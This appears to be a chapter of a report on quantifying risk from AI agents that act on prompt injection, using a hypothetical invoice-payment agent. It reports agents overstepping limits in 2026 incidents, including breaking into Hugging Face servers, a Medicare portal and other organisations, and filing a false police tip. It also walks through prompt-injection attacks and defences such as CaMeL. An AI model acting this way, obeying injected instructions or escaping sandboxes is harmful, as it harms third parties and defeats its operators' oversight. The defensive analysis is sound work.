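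The controls are unlikely to all fail on exactly the same attacks, but a mix of crude and skilled attacks is enough to make the product of their failure rates badly wrong as an estimate of the combined failure rate. In these invented figures, the three controls fail independently within each group of attacks.

| Attacks | Filter misses | Model obeys | Approver misses | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
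| 900 crude | 2% | 1% | 15% | 0.003% |
| 100 skilled | 82% | 41% | 65% | 21.9% |
| All 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 20% | 2.2% |

Each control's overall rate is the same as before, but about 22 attacks succeed instead of one, and the expected yearly loss is about $260,000. Nearly all the successful attacks are skilled ones, which are hard for every control to stop.

Multiplying the rates works if each rate describes only the attacks that got past the earlier controls. In the mixed example, the filter misses 10% of attacks, the model obeys about 34% of those, and the approver misses about 65% of the resulting false payments. The combined rate is 10% × 34% × 65%, or about 2.2%. But to measure those rates, the company has to run the controls together, which is the slow test it hoped to avoid.

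### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is the failure of several controls at once for the same reason. In the payment system, the filter and the agent might use the same language model and so misread the same message. Controls can also fail together because they rely on the same information. An approver who sees only the agent's summary of an email may approve a false payment because the summary is false.

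Reliability engineers often describe this with a beta factor. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) defines it as the probability that a common cause disables the other controls too. If 20% of the model's failures had a cause that also defeated the filter and the approver, at least 1% of attacks would succeed (5% × 20%), ten times the figure from multiplying the three controls' failure rates.

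The classic evidence against assuming independence comes from an experiment on ordinary software. Some engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions, which would then vote on each answer. Voting works well only if the versions make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do, using 27 programs written from the same specification by students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile.

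Every program passed 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, there would have been fewer than 130 cases with more than one failure.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The shared faults occurred across both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation, that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working separately make the same mistakes on those parts.

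The experiment covered one small application, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of the voting method disputed the work, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They concluded only that several versions may be less reliable than independence predicts, though they may still be better than one. The fact that different people built the controls is therefore not enough to justify multiplying their failure rates.

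Yang recently measured how often pairs of controls that check an agent's proposed action before it runs miss the same harmful actions. Two language-model judges did so much more often than they would if their errors were independent, and using models from different companies helped little. When a language model was paired with fixed text-matching rules, the rate of shared misses was close to what independence predicts. But Yang could not establish that this pair's errors were independent, and the rules missed many harmful actions in areas they did not cover. The study included no attackers who adapted to the controls, so the results don't show how either pair would perform against someone trying to defeat both controls at once.

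A control's accuracy when tested alone was also a poor guide to what it added to other controls. In one of Yang's comparisons, extra rules made the rule set more accurate but caught nothing that the old rules and a panel of language models, used together, would have missed.

Dependence is hardest to measure for the best controls. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) explains that if a safeguard almost never fails in a test, nobody can tell whether its failures coincide with those of another. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs. The payment company has a milder version of this problem. Showing that its combined failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests of the whole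 system without a failure, and once the company has run those tests, it no longer needs to estimate the combined rate by multiplying the failure rates of the individual controls.

The company can make its controls less likely to fail together by giving them different information. For example, the approver could phone the supplier about any change of bank details, using a number from the company's own records. A false email may get past the filter, the model and the approver, but the call would still reach the real supplier.

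### Limits that hold when the attacker controls the model

Filters, model training and human approval all depend on recognising an attack. Another approach is to assume that the attacker already controls the model, and limit what the agent can then do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test based on this assumption, in which the testers insert the malicious tool call directly instead of searching for a message that would fool the model. The result depends mainly on the code that enforces the limits, so a more persuasive message would not help the attacker.

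The simplest such limit is least privilege. The payment agent needs to look up supplier records but not edit them, so the company can remove its editing tool. After that, no attacker's email, however well written, can make the agent change a record.

Limits like these don't have to make an agent much less useful. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports a revised evaluation of Progent, the language for stating which tool calls an agent may make. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. But the payment agent has to be able to propose payments, so least privilege alone can't prevent it from proposing a false one.

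### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An agent is open to data theft if it can access private data, read untrusted content and send information out. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. If an agent lacks any one of the three, an attacker can't use it to steal data in this way.

Developers have usually responded by blocking the routes through which data can leave. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found the problem, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat, and says that nearly all the vendors fixed it promptly, mostly by this method. An agent can leak data in many ways, such as requesting a web page, loading an image or giving the user a link to click. The payment company could let its agent write only to addresses in the supplier records and prevent it from loading anything from the web. Stolen data could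 still get out if an attacker had taken over a real supplier's mailbox.

The trifecta describes the theft of data, but an attacker who wants a false payment doesn't need the agent to reveal anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader because it includes actions that change something. Under this rule, an agent that works without supervision may have at most two of these properties in one session:

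- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, or work in a test environment with no real data. It could also have full access to the inbox but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent that needs all three properties at once must have human approval or another reliable check.

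In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things as "safe". An agent can do harm with those two alone, without access to private data. For example, if it reads public comments and edits a company's website, an attacker could have it publish a false account number for customers to pay into.

The other pairs can cause losses too. Suppose an agent reads supplier emails and company records but can't send or pay anything. It could still give an employee a summary with the wrong account number, and the employee might pay into that account. Meta counts false information in an agent's reply among the less serious results of prompt injection, but here it could cost $200,000. An agent that never reads hostile text can still delete a database by mistake. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst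 effects of prompt injection and warns that following it is not sufficient.

The payment agent has all three properties, so the rule requires the approver the company already has, who misses 20% of attacks. The rule helps find designs that need more protection, but it doesn't measure the risk that remains once a person supervises them.

### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent keep all three properties and controls how they interact. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two language models. The privileged model plans the work and calls the tools. Untrusted content goes only to the quarantined model, which has no tools.

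Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that the DeepMind team found in his design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. Hidden text in the notes can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. The agent then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

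CaMeL deals with this by keeping track of where each value came from. If the payment agent used CaMeL, and an employee asked it to pay the latest invoice from a supplier called Hartley, it would work like this:

1. The privileged model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python, such as:

```
email = get_latest_email("Hartley")
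bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", email)
propose_payment(bill.amount, bill.account)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program step by step, fetches the email. The privileged model never sees the text.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an amount and an account number in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels both values as coming from an outside email. Anything it computes from them gets the same label. CaMeL's name for these labels is "capabilities", and they can also record who may read a value.
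5. Before calling the payment tool, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policy. The policy might allow a payment only if the account number matches the supplier records, and otherwise ask a person.

Hidden text in the email can't add a step, because the privileged model finished the program before the interpreter opened the email. Splitting the work between two models protects the program's control flow, which is the choice and order of its steps. The labels and policies protect its data flow, which is the movement of values between steps.

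The labels are a form of information-flow control. They stay more informative than they would with a single model because the quarantined model can work on one email at a time, and each answer goes into its own variable.

### Security and usefulness in tests

CaMeL does very well against benchmark attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) extended AgentDojo to tasks shared by several agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it, even though the researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies and were testing only its protection of control flow.

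The policies improve security further but can make the agent much less useful. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary task runs, about half as many as with the policies off. *SecureClaw* (2026) similarly reports that, across all of AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

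Both low completion figures come from researchers presenting rival systems, and SecureClaw's team had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the test. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67% from CaMeL's developers. The models, tasks and policies differed, so none of these figures can be taken as CaMeL's true effect on task completion. If the payment agent lost half its usefulness, staff would have to handle about 55,000 more emails a year.

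The choice of policy can greatly affect how many ordinary tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on AgentDojo, both of which kept attack success below 1%. Under a strict information-flow policy, which blocked every important action once the agent had read untrusted text, the agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks. It completed 62.5% under a policy that checked where the inputs to each action came from and allowed the action if those inputs were acceptable.

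Someone has to write these policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL's developers, whom Willison quotes, acknowledge this burden and also mention user fatigue. An employee who gets too many approval requests may start to approve everything, which would weaken the human check that CaMeL relies on in doubtful cases.

A benchmark's overall attack success rate can also hide how well the policies work. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the banking test's 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the program for the user's task would never contain, such as a transfer when the user had asked only for a summary of recent payments. Planning before reading is generally enough to defeat those attacks, so only the other 47 combinations test whether the labels and policies work.

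### Attacks that CaMeL leaves out

The most important gap for the payment company arises when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in an outside document. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker replaces the file with a request to pay someone else. CaMeL is not meant to prevent this attack. Attacks on Garby and colleagues' own information-flow system succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, both of this kind. Forbidding the agent to act on the file would block the attack, but it would also prevent the agent from doing the task.

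An attacker can do the same to the payment agent by emailing it false bank details. The policy has to compare the account number with a source the attacker can't alter, and a person has to verify any genuine change.

CaMeL also trusts the user's own request. Tallam and Miller point out that an attacker could trick an employee into giving the agent a harmful request. They add that the agent may repeat malicious text in a summary, and the person who reads it may act on it. The policy can't block such a summary because no tool call is involved.

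Secrets can also leak indirectly. If a program contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can read the site's logs can work out the number, even though no message contains it. Garby and colleagues found cases where CaMeL's labels did not track a secret that affected which steps the program skipped. Their own system has a computer-checked proof that rules out this kind of gap, provided the company labels its data correctly and puts checks on the right tools.

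Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them. An agent may include outside text in a request to another agent, which then treats the whole request as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated an attack that exploits this in a group where every agent used CaMeL. Their solution sends instructions and outside data through separate channels. In their benchmark, it reduced the attack success rate from 0.2% to 0.0% but made the agents somewhat less useful, with a smaller loss for the strongest models.

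### A cap on payments

A cap limits the damage when every other control has failed. Suppose the company's payment system refuses any transfer from the agent above a fixed amount, chosen so that a successful attack costs at most $20,000, including the cost of dealing with it. The cap has to be in the payment system, where the agent can't change it.

| Success probability per attack | Chance of at least one success in a year | Expected yearly loss without the cap | Expected yearly loss with the cap |
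|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | $600,000 | $60,000 |
| 1% | 45% | $120,000 | $12,000 |
| 0.1% | 6% | $12,000 | $1,200 |

The cap reduces the expected loss by 90% in every row. The chance of at least one successful attack stays the same, because the cap doesn't reduce the number of attacks or make any of them less likely to work. The cap also lowers the bound that the company has before any testing. If all 60 attacks succeeded, the loss would be $1.2 million instead of $12 million.

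These figures assume that each success leads to one payment. If an attacker gets a false account number into the agent's notes and the company pays ten invoices to it, the loss could be $200,000 again. The company can prevent this by also capping the total that the agent may send to new or recently changed accounts, for example at $100,000 a year. Thefts through those accounts then can't exceed $100,000 a year, no matter how many attacks succeed. Once the agent reaches the cap, staff have to handle any further payments to such accounts.

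Genuine invoices above the cap need another payment route. If an employee pays large invoices by hand but takes the bank details from the email each invoice came in, a false invoice for $200,000 can still be paid. A payment cap also doesn't prevent other kinds of harm. A hijacked agent could still email suppliers' bank details to a stranger, so the company also needs limits on where the agent can send information.

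## What attacks and incidents in deployed systems show

To bound its expected loss, the payment company assumed that 60 hostile emails arrive each year. Attack tests cannot check that number, but evidence from agents in real use can help estimate it. That evidence can also show which controls fail in practice and reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. However, most public reports count failures without counting the agents in use, so the company has to estimate its attack rate mainly from its own logs.

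### Attacks on the public web

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion public web pages. Google's researchers first searched for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of the pages they found were harmless, often articles about prompt injection, so they used a language model to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and people checked the results. A company that counts alerts from its email filter has the same problem, because a security newsletter can set off the filter.

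Many of the injections were harmless to a business like the payment company. Website owners had planted jokes, requests to recommend their products, or instructions to keep AI systems away. A minority tried to steal data or delete files, and Google considered these crude. It saw little use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers both Google's search and a separate one by Forcepoint, a security company. Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but it found the same templates on several websites, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

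Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. Google doesn't give the counts, though, and a 32% rise could easily be chance if it were from 25 pages to 33, but not if it were from 2,500 to 3,300. The search also left out most social media and may have missed unusual wordings. The 32% is reasonable evidence of growing interest, which is how Google interprets it, but it is too uncertain to use as a growth rate in a risk calculation.

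The search also counted hostile pages, not how often agents visited them. Exposure depends on what an agent reads, and the payment agent reads private email, which web archives don't contain. Google's study therefore can't confirm or refute the company's figure of 60 attacks a year. It does suggest that many of those attacks will be crude and that the figure could soon be out of date.

### Which controls fail in practice

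NVIDIA's red team attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The company's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes what the team found in six months of testing agents. The most common failure was not restricting who could give an agent instructions. Several agents had one employee's credentials but accepted instructions from anyone on the internal network. The other recurring failures were tools that could run any code, unrestricted outgoing network connections, and passwords stored where the agent could read them.

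All four flaws can be patched, and a good score on a prompt injection benchmark would not rule out any of them. For example, if any employee could tell the payment agent to propose a payment, a thief with one stolen staff password could do the same without hiding instructions in an email. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how many had each flaw, so its findings can help a company decide what to check but not estimate how likely each flaw is.

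The red team most often faced an instruction telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model as a judge. The team reliably got past both. Controls outside the model worked better. Limits on network connections slowed the team down and made its attacks less reliable, although it still obtained some passwords through the agent's chat replies.

Published vulnerabilities are another source of field evidence, but they are hard to turn into a risk figure. A notice about a flaw in an agent product shows that an attack was possible, but often not whether anyone carried one out. The number of notices also depends on how many researchers examined the product, as with the popular coding agents in OWASP's survey. Fixing a published flaw may not reduce the risk much. In July 2026, OpenAI blocked a flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, after its agents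 had exploited it during tests. Two days after OpenAI reported the flaw to the developer, agents began using a different flaw in the same program to reach the internet.

### Agents that exceeded their authority in tests

In the best-known incidents of 2026, agents exceeded their authority without any outside attacker. Most of these agents were in internal tests, without the safeguards that customers get.

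The Artifactory flaws were part of the largest case. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report (2026), they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

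OpenAI's alarms had worked before the breach. An alert on 27 June led staff to the tests, but the people on call advised that stopping them was unnecessary. After another alert on 5 July, staff took the affected system offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who led the July response did not know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A company that counts an alarm as a control should measure how often staff respond correctly, as well as how often the alarm sounds.

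The breach prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models gained unauthorised access to three organisations across six of those runs. Anthropic and its testing partner had believed the test machines were offline and had told the models so. In four of the six runs, the model recognised that the system was real and continued anyway.

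The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models, in which the institute (AISI) deliberately gave the agents internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and the project's maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm.

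Another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, gained access on 19 June to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. This case suggests that an agent can break into a system even when its task doesn't involve hacking.

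More cases have emerged since October. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 9 October Anthropic disclosed three more kinds of unauthorised action by its agents: sending a false murder tip to police in Philadelphia, submitting a federal form against instructions, and obtaining data from a state website without paying. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May because of a badly configured test. Both accounts are second-hand, so they deserve less weight than the developers' and AISI's own reports.

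### An incident in ordinary use

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a leak during everyday work at a company. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review some changes, and the project's instructions sent it to a settings file for one access token. The file also contained production passwords, and the assistant sent the whole file to an outside AI service in 10 sessions over three weeks. NordLayer, a security vendor, discovered the leak with its own monitoring product, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the case. No attacker was involved, as was also true when the Replit assistant deleted a live database in 2025.

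| Case | Setting | Outcome | Time until the operator noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's tests | Code run on 41 servers, four private repositories taken | 8 days from the start of the breach |
| Three organisations | Anthropic's tests | Unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs | About three months for the earliest |
| Medicare portal | Internal OpenAI agent | Non-public files read | Up to 54 days |
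| AISI's challenge | AISI's tests | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | 3 days |
| Passwords in a settings file | Ordinary use | Passwords sent outside in 10 sessions | Not reported |

These cases belong under a separate entry in the company's inventory, for agents that exceed their authority. None of them began with a hostile email, so they don't help the company estimate the chance that such an email succeeds. The company can't adopt the rates from tests for the separate entry either. AISI stresses that open internet access and disabled filters don't reflect ordinary use. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, which is plausible but is the developer's own judgement.

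### What happens when an agent gets stuck

The cases are more useful for working out what to test. In several, the agent overstepped after it could not finish its task in the permitted way. The agent that entered the Medicare portal had first failed to get data from another Australian health body. The coding assistant found a copy of the project without the settings file it expected, so it retrieved every password and setting it could find on the computer. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. During the Hugging Face breach, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

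AISI also suspects that near-impossible tasks encourage this behaviour. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. But this explanation is incomplete, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

The payment company could test this directly. Its testers could lock a supplier's record, remove an invoice or make a payment route unavailable, and see whether the agent reports the problem or looks for a way around it. For this kind of failure, the number of tasks on which the agent gets stuck is probably a better measure of exposure than the number of emails, and the company can count those tasks from its logs. The length of the task may matter too. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, says that the risk is low while a person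 is chatting with an agent but rises dramatically when someone sets a long, difficult task and walks away.

### Why incident counts do not give a rate

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, keeps a public catalogue of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44, of which 25 involved both exceeding the task's limits and some form of deception. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a security blog's running timeline, also collects reported incidents. Neither count can tell a company how likely an incident is, because a count of public reports combines four quantities:

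**reported incidents = agents in use × incidents per agent × share detected × share of those reported**

Suppose a million agents were in use for a year and the public learned of 44 incidents. The rate would be one incident per 23,000 agents if those were all the incidents, and one per 230 if only one incident in 100 became public. The real number of agents is also unknown, which widens the range further.

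The cases in the table are evidence that detection is incomplete. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that its models had entered, and neither had noticed. The Australian government's systems did not detect the access to the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, says that OpenAI recorded the access only after going back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Few companies that use agents could search their records on that scale, and many keep no such records.

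Reporting is selective and often late. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, and Anthropic started its review two days later. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two testing organisations announced further cases on 4 August. Reports surged in the summer of 2026 partly because people started looking. OpenAI also chose what outsiders would examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the earlier warnings.

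Reporting delays make recent months look safer than they were. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, about the portal 83 days after the event. The email then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tips from the public. Organizations other than AI companies also report slowly. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of the same agency's ordinary data breaches. The agency reported 117 of 165 breaches to the privacy regulator 50 days or more after learning of them.

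Some claims suggest far more incidents than the public lists contain. ITPro repeats an unverified claim that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of security breaches by their agents. Cross reports that nearly half of the security and technology professionals surveyed by the security company Salt Security confirmed or suspected that an agent had taken an unauthorised action in the past year. But that figure includes unconfirmed suspicions and doesn't distinguish a firm with one incident from a firm with 50.

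Even when the number of runs is known, the incident rate depends on what was tested and which actions were counted. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8.2% of its runs, and Anthropic found unauthorised access in 0.004%, a roughly 2,000-fold difference. AISI ran one difficult challenge with open internet access and counted a wide range of actions, while Anthropic searched a large and varied collection of tests for one particular outcome. Both figures may be correct, but neither is a general rate of misbehaviour for AI agents.

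### Updating the attack rate from logs

The payment company knows how many agents it runs, so it can do better with its own logs. A common method assumes that attacks arrive at random, at a steady average rate of λ a year. The number of attacks in t years then follows a Poisson distribution.

Before looking at the logs, the company expresses its uncertainty about λ as a gamma distribution. This has two parameters, a and b, which work as if the company had already seen a attacks in b years. The gamma distribution is convenient because it keeps its form when new data arrive. The prior is proportional to λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ), and the chance of seeing k attacks in t years is proportional to λ^k × e^(−tλ). Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + t in place of b. The average of a gamma distribution is the first parameter divided by the second, so:

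**updated estimate of λ = (a + k)/(b + t)**

Suppose the company's estimate of 60 attacks a year is mostly guesswork. It could choose a = 6 and b = 0.1, which gives an average of 60 and a 90% chance that the true rate is between 26 and 105. Over the next six months, staff confirm 24 attacks. The new estimate is (6 + 24)/(0.1 + 0.5), or 50 a year, with a 95% chance that the true rate is below 66.

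This calculation assumes that the company detects every attack. If it detects only a share d, attacks appear in the logs at a rate of dλ, and b + t becomes b + dt. The same 24 confirmed attacks then imply a higher rate:

| Share of attacks detected | Estimated attacks per year | 95% upper limit | Expected yearly loss at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 66 | $66,000 |
| 80% | 60 | 79 | $79,000 |
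| 40% | 100 | 132 | $132,000 |
| 20% | 150 | 198 | $198,000 |

The last column uses the earlier upper bound of 0.5% on the success probability and a loss of $200,000 per success. Its figures combine two 95% limits, so their overall confidence could be as low as 90%. The figures are probably too low, because undetected attacks are likely to be the most skilful and may succeed more often than the attacks in the test.

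To estimate d, the company can plant harmless test attacks in the mail and count how many its filter and staff catch. If they catch 40 out of 50, the estimate is 80%, but the true share could be as low as 68% at 95% confidence. Using 68% raises the upper limit from 79 attacks a year to 90.

Planted attacks measure detection only for the kinds of attack that somebody thought to plant. The logs can't be used to work out the detection rate for other kinds, because 24 logged attacks in six months could mean 48 attacks a year with perfect detection or 240 a year with 20% detection. Keeping logs for longer would give a more precise rate of detected attacks, but it would not show which of these is true.

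The estimate also assumes a steady rate, which the company should check. If the 24 attacks arrived as 1, 0, 2, 18, 1 and 2 in successive months, one attacker probably sent most of the 18, because a month with 18 attacks is extremely unlikely under a Poisson model with an average of four. The company should then count campaigns instead of emails and use a success rate per campaign. If attacks are becoming more common, as Google's study suggests, it should also give recent months more weight.

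Logs are much less useful for estimating the success probability. If 60 attacks arrive in a year and none succeeds, the company can at best add 60 failed attacks to the 600 from its tests, which lowers the upper bound from 0.5% to 0.45%. Even this is valid only if the agent has not changed and staff are sure they would have noticed a theft.

### Where field evidence and tests agree

NVIDIA's red team reliably got past controls that depend on a model's judgement, which supports the main result of the adaptive tests. The field evidence also supports limits that ordinary code enforces, although it shows how often organisations set them up wrongly. For example, Anthropic's models got onto the internet through a connection that should not have existed. A test of the payment system should therefore check that the payment cap is switched on and that the agent has only the permissions its owner thinks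 it has.

Tests and web searches differ most on how skilled attackers are. In tests, determined people and search programs defeat nearly every published defence, while Google and Forcepoint found mostly crude attempts on the web. The findings are compatible because most real attackers don't currently bother with the strongest attacks that tests show are possible. That may soon change. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper.

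It is less clear whether newer models are safer in use. They resist hidden instructions better in developers' tests, yet almost all the unsanctioned actions in AISI's runs came from Mythos 5, a recent and very capable model. A model can improve at resisting an attacker's instructions without improving at staying within its authority. In Anthropic's three incidents, the newest model was the only one that stopped after realising that its target was real. Anthropic warns against concluding much from that, because the three models faced different situations.

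A long-term comparison of incident rates between organisations with different controls would help to answer such questions. The catalogues, surveys and incident reports from 2026 can't replace one because they don't follow the same organisations over several years or record how much work their agents did. The comparison would also have to measure what share of its incidents each organisation detects. A company that has 10 incidents and detects 90% of them records nine, while one that has 30 and detects 20% records six and would look safer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. To allow a comparison of rates, the companies would also need to publish the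 number of tasks their agents performed.

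## Estimating the size of the loss

With 60 attacks a year and a success probability of at most 0.5%, the upper bound on the payment company's expected loss is $60,000 a year. If the payment cap limits every loss to $20,000, the bound falls to $6,000. Both figures use a single value for the number of attacks and for the cost of a success, and exclude anything an attacker might take besides money. A fuller estimate uses a range for each input and includes losses that the cap doesn't limit.

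### Frequency, success and cost in FAIR

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a common method for expressing cyber risk in money. Older standards such as ISO/IEC 27005 explain how to organise a risk assessment, but as *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) points out, they don't prescribe one way to estimate how often losses happen or how large they are. FAIR builds both estimates from smaller parts. The Center for Internet Security's *FAIR* defines these parts, which closely match the formula for expected loss.

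| FAIR's term | Meaning | Payment company |
|---|---|---|
| Threat event frequency | Attack attempts per year | 60 |
| Vulnerability | Share of attempts that cause a loss | At most 0.5% |
| Loss event frequency | The first two multiplied | At most 0.3 a year |
| Primary loss | Direct costs, such as response and replacement | Within the $20,000 |
| Secondary loss | Later costs, such as fines and damage to reputation | Within the $20,000 |

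"Vulnerability" here means a probability, whereas security staff normally use the word for a flaw in software.

A FAIR analysis covers one loss scenario at a time, so the company needs a separate scenario for each kind of harm its agent can cause. If the database the agent uses to look up suppliers also holds customer records, a hijacked agent could email those records to an attacker. The payment cap would not limit the resulting cost of legal claims, fines and lost customers.

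That cost is hard to estimate. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* reports that breaches involving AI tools that staff use without approval cost $670,000 more, on average, than standard incidents. Those are different incidents at different companies, so the figure gives only a rough idea of scale. The range for stolen records in the next table is an assumption.

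### Running the simulation

The company gives each uncertain input a low, middle and high value, and is 90% sure that the true value lies between the low and the high.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| Success probability per attack | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Share of successes that also take customer records | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Cost of a theft of records | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million |

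The 0.5% comes from the 600 clean tests. The rest of that row also depends on what the company believed about the agent before the tests. For simplicity, each false payment costs the full $20,000.

Setting every input to its high value gives an expected loss of $1.2 million a year. If the inputs are independent, though, the chance that all four are that high at once is only 1 in 160,000. A Monte Carlo simulation avoids this exaggeration by drawing the inputs at random, many times over:

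1. The program draws a number of attacks, a success probability and a share from their ranges. In this example each range follows a lognormal distribution, in which double the middle value is as likely as half of it.
2. It multiplies the first two to get the expected number of successes, then draws the actual number for that year from a Poisson distribution. The answer is usually zero.
3. For each success, it adds $20,000. It also decides at random, using the share it drew, whether the attacker took records, and if so it draws a cost and adds that.
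4. It saves the total as one possible year and starts again.

With enough runs, the results settle at about these values:

| Loss in the year | Share of simulated years |
|---|---|
| More than nothing | 9% |
| More than $20,000 | 2% |
| More than $100,000 | 1.1% |
| More than $1 million | 0.6% |
| More than $10 million | 0.06% |

The average loss is $33,000 a year, of which $31,000 comes from stolen records. The $6,000 bound was correct for false payments, but it did not cover stolen records, which account for most of the risk.

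Multiplying the middle values would have given only $7,200. The average is higher because the ranges extend much further above the middle than below it. For example, a theft of records costs $1 million in the middle case and $2.7 million on average.

The simulation also assumes that the inputs vary independently. If skilled attackers arrive in waves, the number of attacks and the success probability will rise together. If the two always rose and fell together, the average would be about $50,000. A Bayesian network can represent such links because it allows the value of one input to depend on another. Wang, Neil and Fenton rebuilt FAIR as a Bayesian network in 2019.

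### Which input drives the answer

To see which input matters most, the company can move each input from its low to its high value while keeping the others at their middle values.

| Input | Expected yearly loss at its low value | Expected yearly loss at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | $3,600 | $14,400 |
| Success probability per attack | $1,440 | $36,000 |
| Share of successes that take records | $4,200 | $13,200 |
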